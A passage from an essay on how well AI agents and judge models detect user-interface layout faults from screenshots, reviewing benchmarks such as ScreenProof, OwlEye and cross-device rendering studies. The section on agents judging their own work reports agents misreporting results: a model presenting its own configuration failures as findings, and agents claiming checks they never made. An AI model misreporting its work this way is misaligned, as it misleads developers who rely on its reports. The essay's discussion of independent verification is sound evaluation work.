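A written specification can also take the place of a reference image. Training raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 57.2 to 70.0 on Webdev-Bench projects that started from text alone, a larger gain than the rise from 51.7 to 58.9 on projects that started by copying a screenshot. The text-only projects still had explicit requirements. *WatchPoint* (September 2026) similarly uses a simulated user that opens the live site, clicks through it, reads the computed styles and compares measurements with expected values.

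In *WebGen-Agent*, an agent builds a site from a written request, and a model judges whether the site looks satisfactory. This is closer to how many people now use coding agents, since they describe what they want without a finished design. The value of the feedback depends on whether the model can recognise a faulty screen without a reference design.

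## Whether agents can tell a faulty screen from a sound one

Without a target image, an agent has to find faults using only what it knows about how screens should look. Some faults are faults in any design, such as a Send button that runs off the screen. Others depend on the rest of the page, such as a sharp-cornered button among rounded ones. Even an obvious fault takes some reasoning to recognise. In an example from *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a pop-up covers a button, and a model has to identify both elements, see that they overlap and infer that the user can't press the button.

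*ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a phone screenshot and asked them to draw a box around every fault.

### How the test works

Marking faults on real screenshots by hand is slow, and people disagree about what counts as a fault. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote a program that adds faults to good HTML pages. It changes one thing in a page's code, renders the page again and reads the position of the changed element from the browser. In one case it reduces a button's corner radius from 28 pixels to 9 and leaves the cards at 28. The program can identify the faulty element exactly because it made the change, and it discards any copy on which the change isn't visible.

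The main test has 2,765 screenshots:

- **General faults** (920) are wrong in any design, such as overlapping elements, faint text or a missing image.
- **Local style faults** (576) give one element a different colour, surface, corner radius or icon from similar elements on the page.
- **Foreign components** (662) come from another phone maker's design, such as an iPhone tab bar on an Android page.
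- **Clean screens** (607) have nothing to find. Of these, 120 are real and 487 are AI-generated.

Each faulty screen has exactly one fault. To decide whether a model has found it, the test compares the model's box with the true one:

intersection over union = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

The result must be at least 0.5. For the 90-pixel Send button, a box of the right size can be up to 30 pixels too far left or right, since (90 − 30) ÷ (90 + 30) = 0.5. A box of the right height but only 40 pixels wide, drawn around the word "Send", scores 40 ÷ 90 = 0.44, so it counts as a wrong box and the fault counts as missed.

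Three scores summarise the boxes. Precision is the share of a model's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the faults that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't get a good score by drawing boxes around everything. The test also counts false alarms, which are clean screens that a model calls faulty.

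### Many faults missed, many clean screens flagged

| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Style faults and foreign components found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
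| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

ProofJudge is a small model that Sun and colleagues trained for this task. The other five are general models. None of them found even half of the faults in either group, and Claude Opus 5.5, which came closest, also flagged most of the clean screens. The best of nine open models reached an F1 of only 0.15.

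Argon and ProofJudge both found about 40% of all the faults. ProofJudge scored higher because it drew far fewer wrong boxes.

The strict matching rule explains only part of these results. When Sun and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.3, Argon's F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.43. On a sample of 138 screens, higher effort settings gave Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol more time to think and made them two to five times slower, but any gain in F1 was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

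One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 wrong labels, such as pages labelled clean that had a fault and deliberate changes that still looked fine. Leaving out those 85 items changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01, but this is limited reassurance because they are a small part of the test. If the unchecked items are mislabelled as often, several hundred wrong labels remain.

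In another check, three AI models looked for faults on 75 generated pages labeled clean. On 13 of them, at least two models boxed the same place, such as a send button cut off at the edge of the screen. Bad labels account for only some of the false alarms, because even with these pages removed, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of the clean generated pages in that part of the test and Argon flagged 16%.

The main test did not include the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra was tested on a harder version that also required models to judge whether a screen followed a named phone maker's design. It wrongly flagged 80% of the clean screens, compared with Argon's 54%. This suggests a stronger general model doesn't necessarily raise fewer false alarms, although GPT-6 Astra might do better on the main test.

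### Which faults the models miss

| Kind of fault | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | ProofJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different corner radius | 53% | 47% | 41% |
| Different colour | 50% | 40% | 41% |
| Different surface material | 45% | 54% | 44% |
| Foreign component | 43% | 30% | 20% |
| General fault | 38% | 45% | 59% |
| Foreign icon | 15% | 11% | 5% |

The icon faults are a partly unfair test. Sun and colleagues examined 62 of them and judged that 43 looked normal on their page. Only someone who knew the phone maker's icon set would object to those 43, and the models had no information about which phone maker to expect. Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol found none of them, but they also found only about a quarter of the 19 icons that visibly clashed with the page.

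Many of the colour faults are also small. The typical one changes a thin accent inside a larger control, affecting less than 3% of the pixels in the box.

A separate test covers how text is laid out on the page. It has 367 faults, 75 clean pages and 71 "hard negatives", which are pages where the program made the same unusual change to every similar element so that the page stayed consistent.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | ProofJudge |
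|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word broken in the middle | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Needless ellipsis | 81% | 81% | 82% | 96% |
| Short label wraps onto a second line | 43% | 26% | 43% | 26% |
| One word or character alone on the last line | 22% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| Characters touch | 17% | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| *All text faults found* | 47% | 54% | 72% | 43% |
| *Clean pages flagged* | 32% | 49% | 80% | 15% |
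| *Hard negatives flagged* | 56% | 68% | 96% | 13% |

The models are good at noticing broken words but much worse at noticing small differences in position and spacing. Claude Opus 5.5 finds most of the touching characters but flags nearly every page, so its reports don't help a developer choose which pages to fix.

Pretext's developer suggests calculating whether a label will wrap onto a second line. Browser measurements can also show whether one element overlaps another or runs off the screen. A coding agent can use these measurements to find such faults without relying on the picture. There is a stronger case for using a visual judge on faults that are hard to write as a rule, such as a surface that doesn't match its neighbours. The models in this test find about half of those.

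The leading models correctly answered nearly every general design question asked in words. When Sun and colleagues drew a red box around a fault and asked what was wrong, the models tested named it in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. Models have more trouble finding an unmarked fault on a whole screen without also reporting things that are fine.

### A small model trained for the task

ProofJudge is the open model Qwen3.5-9B with extra training. Before that training, the model scored 0.04 on the main test. The training set has 11,424 images, and 42% of the examples are clean pages, so that the model also learns when to report nothing. *Minuku*, a display-checking system for mobile apps, takes a similar approach because general vision models lack specific knowledge of what a correct display looks like.

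Training of this kind can easily teach a model to judge screenshots by their source instead of their faults. In one failed run, Sun and colleagues added 2,592 real screenshots, all labelled clean. The model learned to treat real screenshots as clean, and it flagged none of the faulty real Android screens in a later test. In an earlier run, every faulty training image was AI-generated. That model flagged 49% of the clean generated screens but only 4% of the clean real ones.

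The final version also applies a confidence threshold, keeping a finding only if the estimated chance that the screen is clean is below about 1%. Without this threshold, it flags 25% of the clean real screens and 58% of the clean generated ones, yet its F1 falls only from 0.48 to 0.46. F1 hardly reflects these false alarms because 78% of the screens in the test are faulty. A developer who compared models by F1 alone could choose one that flags most clean screens.

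ProofJudge had an advantage because the same program made the faults in its training data and in the test, although the pages were different. Sun and colleagues also tried seven versions on the main test and picked one of the best, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should. ProofJudge costs an estimated $0.04 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4.42 for Argon.

### Repairing the faults

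Sun and colleagues then tested whether a report of a fault helps an agent fix it. They used 85 pages with one local style fault each and 40 clean pages. The correct value was always visible elsewhere on the page, so if one button had 7-pixel corners and the others had 20, the right repair was 20.

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the repairs, using the page's code, a screenshot and one of several kinds of help. A repair counted as successful if it removed at least three quarters of the wrong pixels inside the faulty element's box. It counted as harmful if more than 1% of the pixels changed outside that box, or anywhere on a clean page.

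| Help given to the fixer | Faults repaired | Faulty pages harmed elsewhere | Clean pages changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 12% |
| The true finding | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Argon's findings | 55% | 11% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| None, but only on pages that Argon flags | 72% | 0% | 10% |
| None, but only on pages that ProofJudge flags | 28% | 0% | 5% |

The fixer did much worse with Argon's findings than with no help, because it had been told to fix the reported problems that were real and change nothing else. Suppose the Send button has the wrong corners but Argon reports a problem with the title's colour. The fixer either believes the report and changes a title that was fine, or disbelieves it and changes nothing. Either way, the button keeps the wrong corners, a mistake the fixer would probably have found by itself.

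A looser instruction, such as "check these places first, then the rest of the page", might avoid much of this damage. But it could also lead to more changes on clean pages, which the strict wording was meant to prevent.

The most surprising result is that GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 95% of the faults with no help. In the main test, where it had only a screenshot, it found roughly half of the faults of the same kinds. The two tests used different pages and instructions, but access to the code probably explains much of the difference. An inconsistent button is easy to find when the stylesheet gives it a radius of 7 and the others 20.

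This result may make the fixer look better than it is. In a first run, the faulty value stood out in the code as an inline style, so Sun and colleagues discarded the results. In the final run they wrote the fault as an ordinary rule at a random place in the stylesheet, but they warn that it may still be easier to spot than an inconsistency an AI wrote by accident. All the pages were HTML with ordinary styles, so the test doesn't show how well an agent would find the same fault in code that draws on a canvas.

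The 12% in the first row is 5 of the 40 clean pages. This shows that the fixer sometimes changes pages it should leave alone, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. Argon's 15% is 6 pages, and a difference of one page is too small to show whether Argon's findings increase the harm to clean pages.

A result of 0 out of 40 doesn't prove that there is no risk. If an agent changed 7% of clean pages, the chance that it would leave all 40 alone would be

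0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. In the case of the true finding, the 0% is also no surprise, since the true finding for a clean page is that there is nothing to fix. A team that wants to know whether an agent harms fewer than one page in a hundred would need about 300 clean pages without a single failure.

### Why Argon does much better on OwlEye

Argon appears to judge screens well on another set of screenshots, which comes from *Owl Eyes* (2020). That paper describes OwlEye, a tool that collects screenshots from Android apps and looks for display problems. Sun and colleagues used 600 of these real screenshots. Half have a problem such as overlapping text, a missing image or a null value, where the app shows an error word in place of real data.

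| Model | Faulty screens flagged | Normal screens flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 28% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 53% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 63% | 0.76 |
| ProofJudge | 71% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Flagging every screen | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

Argon's F1 of 0.86 on OwlEye and its 0.37 on the main test measure different things, so they don't conflict. On OwlEye a model only has to report whether the screen has a problem, while on the main test it also has to draw a box around the right element. The OwlEye score is also generous, since a program that flags every screen gets 0.67, as the last row shows.

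Argon often flags a faulty screen without correctly locating the fault. In the repair test, the fixer saw only the pages that Argon flagged and repaired 72% of the faults, so Argon must have flagged at least 72% of the faulty pages. On the main test, it correctly boxed only about half of such faults. If it flagged 72% of the faulty screens in the main test, its F1 for yes-or-no verdicts would be about 0.81, close to its OwlEye score.

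*MUIAnno* (2026), which tests how well models pick out the elements on mobile screens, helps explain the gap. It finds that current models capture the broad layout better than the precise details of each element, and that small and nested elements are especially hard.

The faults also differ, since a missing image or a null value is much more obvious than an accent in a slightly different colour. ProofJudge, which was trained on artificial faults, ranks first on the main test but behind the leading general models on OwlEye.

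Faults in real screens can be hard for models to detect. *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise exact element boundaries, notice missing content and compare one screen with the next. Design experts labelled its 4,759 pages from Chinese-language apps. Nine general models averaged an F1 of only 0.22 on text overflow and 0.11 on text that differs between screens when it should match. These models came out before Argon, which might do considerably better.

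Results on artificial faults are still a useful guide to how models behave on real screens. Sun and colleagues ranked 21 models and versions on both their own test and OwlEye. The two rankings for false alarms had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For F1, the correlation was 0.58. A model that flags clean pages in the artificial test will therefore very likely do so on real ones, but success at finding artificial faults is a weaker guide to success at finding real faults.

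### What a warning is worth when most pages are sound

Most pages that an agent builds probably have no serious fault. Two AI models checked 64 generated pages for general faults and found them on 11% and 14% of the pages. If about one page in ten is faulty, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false warnings than true ones.

Let p be the share of pages that are faulty, d the share of faulty pages that the judge flags and f the share of sound pages that it flags. The share of warnings that are right is then

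dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 pages, 100 of them faulty, using assumed rates. The main test reports how many faults a model boxes correctly, not how many faulty pages it flags. A model that boxes the wrong element on a faulty page has still flagged the page, so Argon's rate of flagging faulty pages on that test is at least the 40% in the top row.

| Assumed judge | Faulty pages flagged | Sound pages flagged | Share of warnings that are right | Faulty pages missed |
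|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, with 40% detection and 18% false alarms | 40 | 162 | 20% | 60 |
| Argon, with 72% detection (as in the repair test) and 18% false alarms | 72 | 162 | 31% | 28 |
| Argon, with its OwlEye rates of 96% and 28% | 96 | 252 | 28% | 4 |
| ProofJudge, with 40% detection and 9% false alarms | 40 | 81 | 33% | 60 |
| ProofJudge first, then GPT-6.1 Sol, with 28% and 4% | 28 | 36 | 44% | 72 |

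In every row, most warnings are wrong. With a detection rate of 72%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 8% for most warnings to be right.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after a warning. If a designer reviews each flagged page, then at the rates in the top row they still check only about 200 pages instead of 1,000, but 60 of the 100 faulty pages are released without review. If an agent tries to repair every flagged page, it works on 162 sound pages and may damage some of them. Combining two judges gives fewer false warnings but misses more faults, because a page is flagged only if both judge it faulty.

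The missed faults are the greater problem for developers who want to drop layout rules. A flexbox rule prevents some faults. Without it, those faults become more common and the judge has to catch them. Argon's OwlEye rates would be good enough for many purposes, since only 4 faulty pages would remain among the 652 that it passed. But those rates apply to conspicuous faults, and an agent's mistakes may not be conspicuous.

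### Judging their own work

In all these tests, the models judged pages supplied by someone else. A coding agent usually judges its own, and it may have the same blind spots when reviewing a page as when building it. In one such case, Sun and colleagues asked a leading model for a page in the style of ColorOS 17, a phone interface whose maker publishes few of its design rules. The model drew the navigation bar of an older version, and three AI judges missed the mistake.

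The leading models scored 91% to 99% on questions about Google's well-documented Material 3 Expressive style, but only 14% to 32% on questions about MagicOS 11, which has little public documentation. The same problem would arise with a company's private design rules. Using a second model as the judge doesn't help much if neither model has seen the rules, so the team has to write them down.

In other kinds of work, agents also hand in results with faults that a careful reviewer would catch. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by Epoch's standards for its own staff. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. This doesn't show whether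 Fable 5.1 failed to see the clutter or thought the chart was good. The model handles plain charts well, and Epoch now partly automates them.

GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in a research task. It set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. An agent checking a screen could make the same kind of error by mistaking a blank area caused by a failed image for part of the design.

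Newer models still fall short on these tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch's tasks didn't test interface checking, so they don't show how often an agent would approve a faulty screen it had made.

An agent may also report a check that it never made, or made badly. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can create a website and check that all its features work. Those checks are useful only if the agent looks at the finished page and reports the results honestly. The model in *Bowerbird* seldom looked at its finished page before training. Luu's fabricated video shows that even visual evidence can be false. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) answer "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" after testing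 whether agents could discover a new training technique.

These cases don't show how often agents make false claims about screens. Developers can reduce the risk by having a separate program render the final version and save the screenshot, instead of accepting a picture or a written report from the agent. They can also plant a few known faults, as Sun and colleagues did, and count how many the agent reports. The test should also include pages without faults, since an agent that reports a fault on every page would otherwise get a perfect score.

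## Why one correct screenshot does not establish a correct layout

Even a judge that never made a mistake could approve only the screenshots it received, and each screenshot shows a page in one environment. Suppose that a page has to work at 4 screen widths, with 3 text sizes, in 5 languages and in 2 colour themes, and that its main list may be empty, typical or very long. The number of renderings to get right is

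4 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 360

One correct screenshot shows that the layout is correct in only one of the 360 cases. The rule that keeps the Send button 16 pixels from the edge applies in all of them, and at widths nobody thought to list.

### Which renderings to check

It isn't necessary to check all 360. For example, changing the theme usually affects colours but not positions, so a check of positions can use just one theme, which halves the number.

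Software testers often choose cases so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here that takes 20 renderings, because each of the 5 languages has to appear at each of the 4 widths. A tester can spread the text sizes, themes and list lengths over those 20 so that every other pair occurs too. These renderings will expose a label that is always too long in German on the narrowest screen. They may miss one that is too long only when the user has also chosen the largest text, because language, width and text size have 60 combinations and 20 renderings can include only a third of them.

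A layout can also break between the widths chosen for testing. Suppose a page switches from one column to two at 600 pixels, but the two columns need 680 pixels to fit. The page is broken at every width from 600 to 679, yet it passes at 320, 375, 768 and 1,280. The faulty switch is a layout rule, so using rules doesn't guarantee a sound layout. A better rule would move the second column below the first whenever it doesn't fit, without anyone having to work out the number 680.

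Programs can check some things in every rendering. *WebCoderBench* (2026) includes an automatic test that opens a page on an emulated iPhone 12 Pro and looks for unexpected sideways scrolling. The test is exact and takes little computation, but a page that cuts off its overflowing content would pass. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), a model rates phone and tablet screenshots from 1 to 5, considering whether the content overflows, the navigation suits the device, the buttons are at least 44 pixels across and the text is readable without zooming. A program could measure the buttons and the overflow, but deciding whether a menu suits a phone takes judgement. A team could therefore run the measurements on all 360 renderings and show a person or a model only a sample.

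### A close copy with rigid code

Instead of rendering a page many times, a team could look in its code for signs that it will adapt. Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FIGMA2CODE*, did this with 213 designs made in Figma, a popular design tool. Ten models, most of them from 2025, each received a picture of the design and the design file, which lists the position, size and style of every element. The instructions explicitly asked for pages that would adapt to other screens and be easy to maintain. Six measures matter here:

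- **Visual similarity** compares the page with the design using an image-recognition model. A score of 1 is a perfect match.
- **Pixel error** is the average difference between matching pixels, where 0 means the pictures are identical.
- **Relative units** is the share of layout settings that use units such as percentages, which scale with the screen or the text.
- **Absolute positioning** is the share of positioned elements that the code places by coordinates.
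- **Semantic tags** is the share of elements whose HTML tag names their role, such as "header" or "nav".
- **Arbitrary values** is the share of style classes that contain a one-off value, such as a width of exactly 123 pixels, where the code could have used a standard size.

Gui and colleagues also tested a mechanical converter, which translates the design file by fixed rules without a language model.

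| Method | Visual similarity | Pixel error | Relative units | Absolute positioning | Semantic tags | Arbitrary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical converter | 0.6219 | 0.1205 | 0% | 58% | 0.01% | 24.94% |
| GPT-5 | 0.8405 | 0.1874 | 1.73% | 14.35% | 15.37% | 37.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8110 | 0.1936 | 4.43% | 10.51% | 28.98% | 25.46% |
| Grok 4 | 0.7997 | 0.1822 | 2.30% | 31.09% | 13.88% | 49.97% |
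| Llama 4 Scout | 0.6184 | 0.2375 | 4.72% | 1.42% | 35.76% | 0.87% |

The mechanical converter had the lowest pixel error of any method, but its code was the most rigid. GPT-5 scored highest on visual similarity, but more than a third of its style classes contained one-off values. Llama 4 Scout had the cleanest code of the ten models, although its output was one of the poorest visual matches.

The two measures of likeness disagree sharply about the converter, which comes first on pixel error but would rank below eight of the ten models on visual similarity. Pixel error depends heavily on large areas of background. If a black button of 90 by 40 pixels disappears from a white page of 375 by 800, the error rises by only

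(90 × 40) ÷ (375 × 800) = 0.012

Gui and colleagues compared pixel error with human ratings and found that they sometimes disagreed. Some pages with missing content had a low error because the background matched, and some good copies had a high error because the background was a different colour. A page can therefore be close to the design by one measure and not by another, even at the size of the original picture.

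The code measure for absolute positioning also has a problem. It leaves out elements in the normal flow, so it isn't a share of the whole page. A page with 5 absolute elements out of 10 positioned ones scores 50%, which looks worse than the 30% for a page with 60 out of 200.

The measures can also conflict. When the model ERNIE 4.5 had only the picture, its code used almost no absolute positioning and more relative units than it did with the design file. Gui and colleagues therefore describe code written from pictures as the most responsive. But they report in an appendix that this code used flexbox or grid in only 0.5% of its containers, compared with 41% when ERNIE 4.5 had both the picture and the file. Since it rarely used flexbox or grid, the model may have avoided absolute positioning mainly by building very simple pages.

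All these code measures are proxies, because Gui and colleagues didn't render the pages again at other sizes. They found that models that copied a design closely often wrote rigid-looking code, but they didn't measure how many of the pages would break on a phone.

### Judging the code against what a design needs

Counting absolute positioning also treats every use of it as a fault. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *TaoD2C-Bench* that some designs require it, for instance when one element must lie on top of another. They describe a shopping page whose filter needs absolute positioning and another design whose cards must stay in the normal flow.

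Two senior engineers examined 2,861 commercial designs and marked which components the code for each design should use, how it should group and align them, and how it should position individual elements. A third expert reviewed the results, and the whole process took 18 months. The engineers distinguished what a design requires from what it allows. For example, to push two items to opposite ends of a toolbar, the code could use either a rule that spreads the items out or an automatic margin. A fixed gap that happens to be the right width would look the same at the original size but would count as a mistake.

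Shi and colleagues tested eight models on 421 of the designs, first without the engineers' requirements and then with them. The scores for alignment and positioning are F1 scores out of 100.

| Set-up | Alignment | Positioning | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models, design only | 23.3 | 32.2 | 80.2 |
| Average of eight models, requirements supplied | 41.1 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, design only | 24.6 | 33.8 | 83.0 |
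| Gemini 3.1 Pro, requirements supplied | 57.8 | 77.1 | 84.5 |

The requirements greatly improved the code but hardly changed the pictures. An agent that compared its page with the design image would have had almost no sign that the first version was worse.

The low scores in the first row are partly due to the task, because one screenshot can't show whether a gap is fixed or stretches with the screen. The models had to guess, while the engineers could draw on years of experience. But the models did poorly on alignment even when given the answer in writing. A written requirement helps a lot, though someone still has to check that the code follows it.

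This test is fairer than a simple count because it accepts several solutions and allows absolute positioning where appropriate. But it doesn't measure how often breaking a requirement causes a visible fault on another screen.

### Generated pages on nine browsers and devices

In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI tools rebuild each of 60 existing web pages from a screenshot. After removing pages that were blank, malformed or otherwise unsuitable, they had 254 left. They opened each of these in nine environments, three on phones and six on desktop computers, and used Chrome on Windows as the reference. Two experienced annotators compared the other eight renderings with it. They accepted sensible rearrangement for a small screen and marked only failures that a user would notice.

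Of the 203 generated pages in the main analysis, 139 (68%) failed in at least one environment. Among 60 comparable pages written by people, 24 (40%) failed. Nearly all the failures appeared when the device changed. Only 1% of the generated pages failed solely because the browser changed.

The table gives the results for four of the tools. A model rated the quality of the pages in a single environment.

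| Source of the pages | Pages that failed somewhere | Quality rating (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 5 of 19 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 33 | 9.4 |
| Cursor | 11 of 14 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43 of 43 | 8.6 |

Every page from GPT-5.1 failed at one or more sizes, although the model's quality rating was well above that of v0, a commercial website builder that had the lowest failure rate. The groups are small, but a good rating at one size didn't predict how these pages would do at other sizes.

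The code would also have been a poor guide to whether the layout was correct. A keyword search found flexbox in 95% of the cases and a responsive feature of some kind in 97.5%, but the models often left out something that makes these features work. On 41 of the 139 failing pages, the code put elements in a row without letting them wrap when the row became too narrow, and on 27 it gave elements fixed dimensions.

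The most common cause, on 64 pages, was a missing or wrong viewport tag. This is a line of HTML that makes a phone lay out the page at the width of its screen. Without it, the phone lays out the page at desktop width and shrinks the result until the text is too small to read. If adding or correcting the tag had fully repaired all 64 pages, the failure rate would have dropped to 75 in 203, or 37%, about the same as for the pages written by people. This is a best case, because some of those pages had other faults.

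There are other reasons to think current agents would fail less than 68% of the time. The prompts never asked for pages that work on phones, the models are now old, and most of the tools could not check the page on a phone and fix it. The filtering also removed layouts with collapsible menus, a common way to adapt a page to a small screen, so it may have excluded some of the better pages. The 68% is best read as the failure rate when nobody asks for pages that work on other screens or checks them there.

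These results don't clearly favour either side. Using a layout system doesn't guarantee a correct layout, since most of the broken pages used flexbox. A single desktop screenshot can also miss a fault as basic as unreadable text on every phone, which one more rendering would have revealed.

### Existing apps in smaller windows

Phone apps have the same kind of problem. In *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 existing Android apps. Their program explored each app in full screen, then in split-screen mode (where two apps share the display) and in the different positions of a folding phone. People then checked the screenshots for faults.

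| Fault | Full screen | Split screen and folding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off text | 1,242 | 3,528 | 184% |
| Overlapping text | 644 | 1,526 | 137% |
| Covered controls | 414 | 1,224 | 196% |

These are raw counts, and one fault can appear in many screenshots, so a given screen isn't necessarily nearly three times as likely to have cut-off text. But extra screenshots probably don't explain the whole increase, because missing images and empty data, which have little to do with window size, rose only slightly.

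The number of affected apps rose much less than the number of faults. Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 32 of the 50 apps in full screen and 40 in the other modes. Apparently, most of the apps with faults in small windows also had some in full screen, and changing the window exposed many more.

The study tested finished apps, not new code written by agents, so it does not show whether agents handle layout better or worse than people. It does show that window size matters even for released software. A team that lists only the common phone sizes would leave out half-height windows and half-open phones.

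### Edits that disturb the rest of the page

A screenshot also shows the output of only one version of the code. An edit changes the first argument of the rendering function R, so the layout needs checking again in every environment.

In *MT-Web2Code*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents avoid changing the rest of a page when they repair part of it. They removed or damaged parts of 102 finished web pages and asked 13 models to repair them in five successive rounds. In each round, the agent had to rebuild a whole missing region from a picture of it on 53 of the pages; on the other 49, it had to make three small fixes, such as correcting a colour or a margin. Red boxes marked the places to change, and the instructions told the agent to change nothing else.

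When the models rebuilt regions of a page, the best score for preserving the rest was 65.7 out of 100, reached by both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. For small fixes, 11 of the 13 models scored above 95. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a vision model judged the rebuilt pages, while a program compared the pixels after small fixes. A page can also score 99 and still have a real fault, since one displaced button takes up very little of it. Still, large edits seem much more likely to damage other parts of the page.

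Mistakes also built up over the rounds. When Li and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 a sequence of repairs, its results stayed fairly steady if every round started from a correct page, but the same sequence went much worse as the rounds went on if each round started from the model's own earlier work. An agent that approves a slightly wrong page in the first round may therefore make later repairs harder.

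Edits can break how a site works as well as how it looks. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop page that matches its design perfectly but whose product cards don't open anything when clicked. The paper's system maps which files produce which parts of the site and blocks changes to files unrelated to the reported fault. With this map, 1.1% of previously passing tests failed after the next round of updates, compared with 3.0% for the best alternative they tried.

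Both rates look small, but a site goes through many updates. If the rates stayed the same and nobody repaired the failures, the share of tests that had failed at least once after ten updates would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% at the higher rate

1 − 0.989¹⁰ ≈ 10% at the lower rate

These tests cover functions such as logging in, not layout, but the same reasoning applies to layout. A team that relies on screenshots has to retake them after every substantial edit.

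### Rendering every environment

The best reply from developers who want to drop layout rules is that agents can do all this checking. A person would soon tire of comparing 360 screenshots, but a program can compare them all again after each edit.

Many renderings can be compared in little time. Guo and colleagues built a detector called XCompat, which compares two renderings of a page using both the screenshots and the browser's measurements. Each comparison takes 0.127 seconds, so XCompat could compare one reference rendering with the other 359 in a set of 360 in about 46 seconds, plus the time needed to produce the renderings. A tester could also try every whole-pixel width from 320 to 1,920 with the same 90 combinations of text size, language, theme and list length. This would produce 1,601 × 90 = 144,090 renderings and require about five hours of comparisons on one machine.

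XCompat is also fairly accurate. On 408 pairs of renderings from pages its developers had set aside for testing, it found 88 of the 99 failures and raised false alarms on 8 of the other 309 pairs. That rate of 2.6% is far below the false-alarm rates of the general models that checked single screenshots for faults. The tests are different, but comparing two renderings of the same page is probably easier than judging one by itself.

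Language models did slightly worse at the same comparisons and cost much more. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 0.85 with only the browser's data about the page, and 0.78 with the screenshots added. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored lower with the screenshots. At 9 to 14 cents per comparison, checking 359 pairs with one of these models would cost roughly $34 to $51.

A comparison won't detect a fault that also appears in the reference rendering. Guo and colleagues tested only changes of browser and device. Changing the language changes all the text on the page, and nobody has shown that XCompat can separate these expected differences from faults. Even a list of 360 environments may leave out cases such as a customer name with 60 characters.

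A picture of the intended design on another screen can show part of what a single screenshot leaves out. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) includes a bug report about a site that looked acceptable on a phone but was only a stacked copy of the desktop page. Its menu and several sections differed from the phone design, which an overflow check would not have caught. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) supplies desktop, tablet and phone pictures for each of its 100 static pages. Three pictures are far better than one, but the agent's code still has to handle the widths in between.

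Instead of using fixed coordinates, an agent can write the Send button's rule as a line of JavaScript, which covers as many widths as the CSS rule does. A developer who makes this argument no longer relies on screenshots alone, because the page has rules again, and the remaining dispute is about who should write and test them. Flexbox already handles wrapping, long words and large text, while an agent's own code handles only the cases the agent included, at least until someone reports a failure.

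An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give the same agent the same designs and budget under three conditions: using flexbox and grid, using separate coordinates for each width, and writing its own layout code. In each condition, the agent could render its pages as often as the budget allowed. The researchers would then test the pages with widths, text sizes and languages the agent hadn't seen, ask it for several changes, such as a longer label or an extra button, and test again. Programs could count overflows and overlaps, and people who didn't know which condition had produced each page could judge the rest.

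None of the studies described here made that comparison. If the agent's own layout code did as well as flexbox on the unseen settings, both before and after the changes, the case for dropping layout rules would be much stronger. Anyone making the comparison should also record how much code each version needed, because an agent might match flexbox only by rewriting most of its layout code.

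## The structure that agents themselves rely on

After an agent writes interface code, another agent may have to change it, and others may have to operate the page it produces. Experiments on agents in both roles suggest that Bien is only partly right to argue that an agent gets nothing from an abstraction whose purpose is to be read.

### One button, three views

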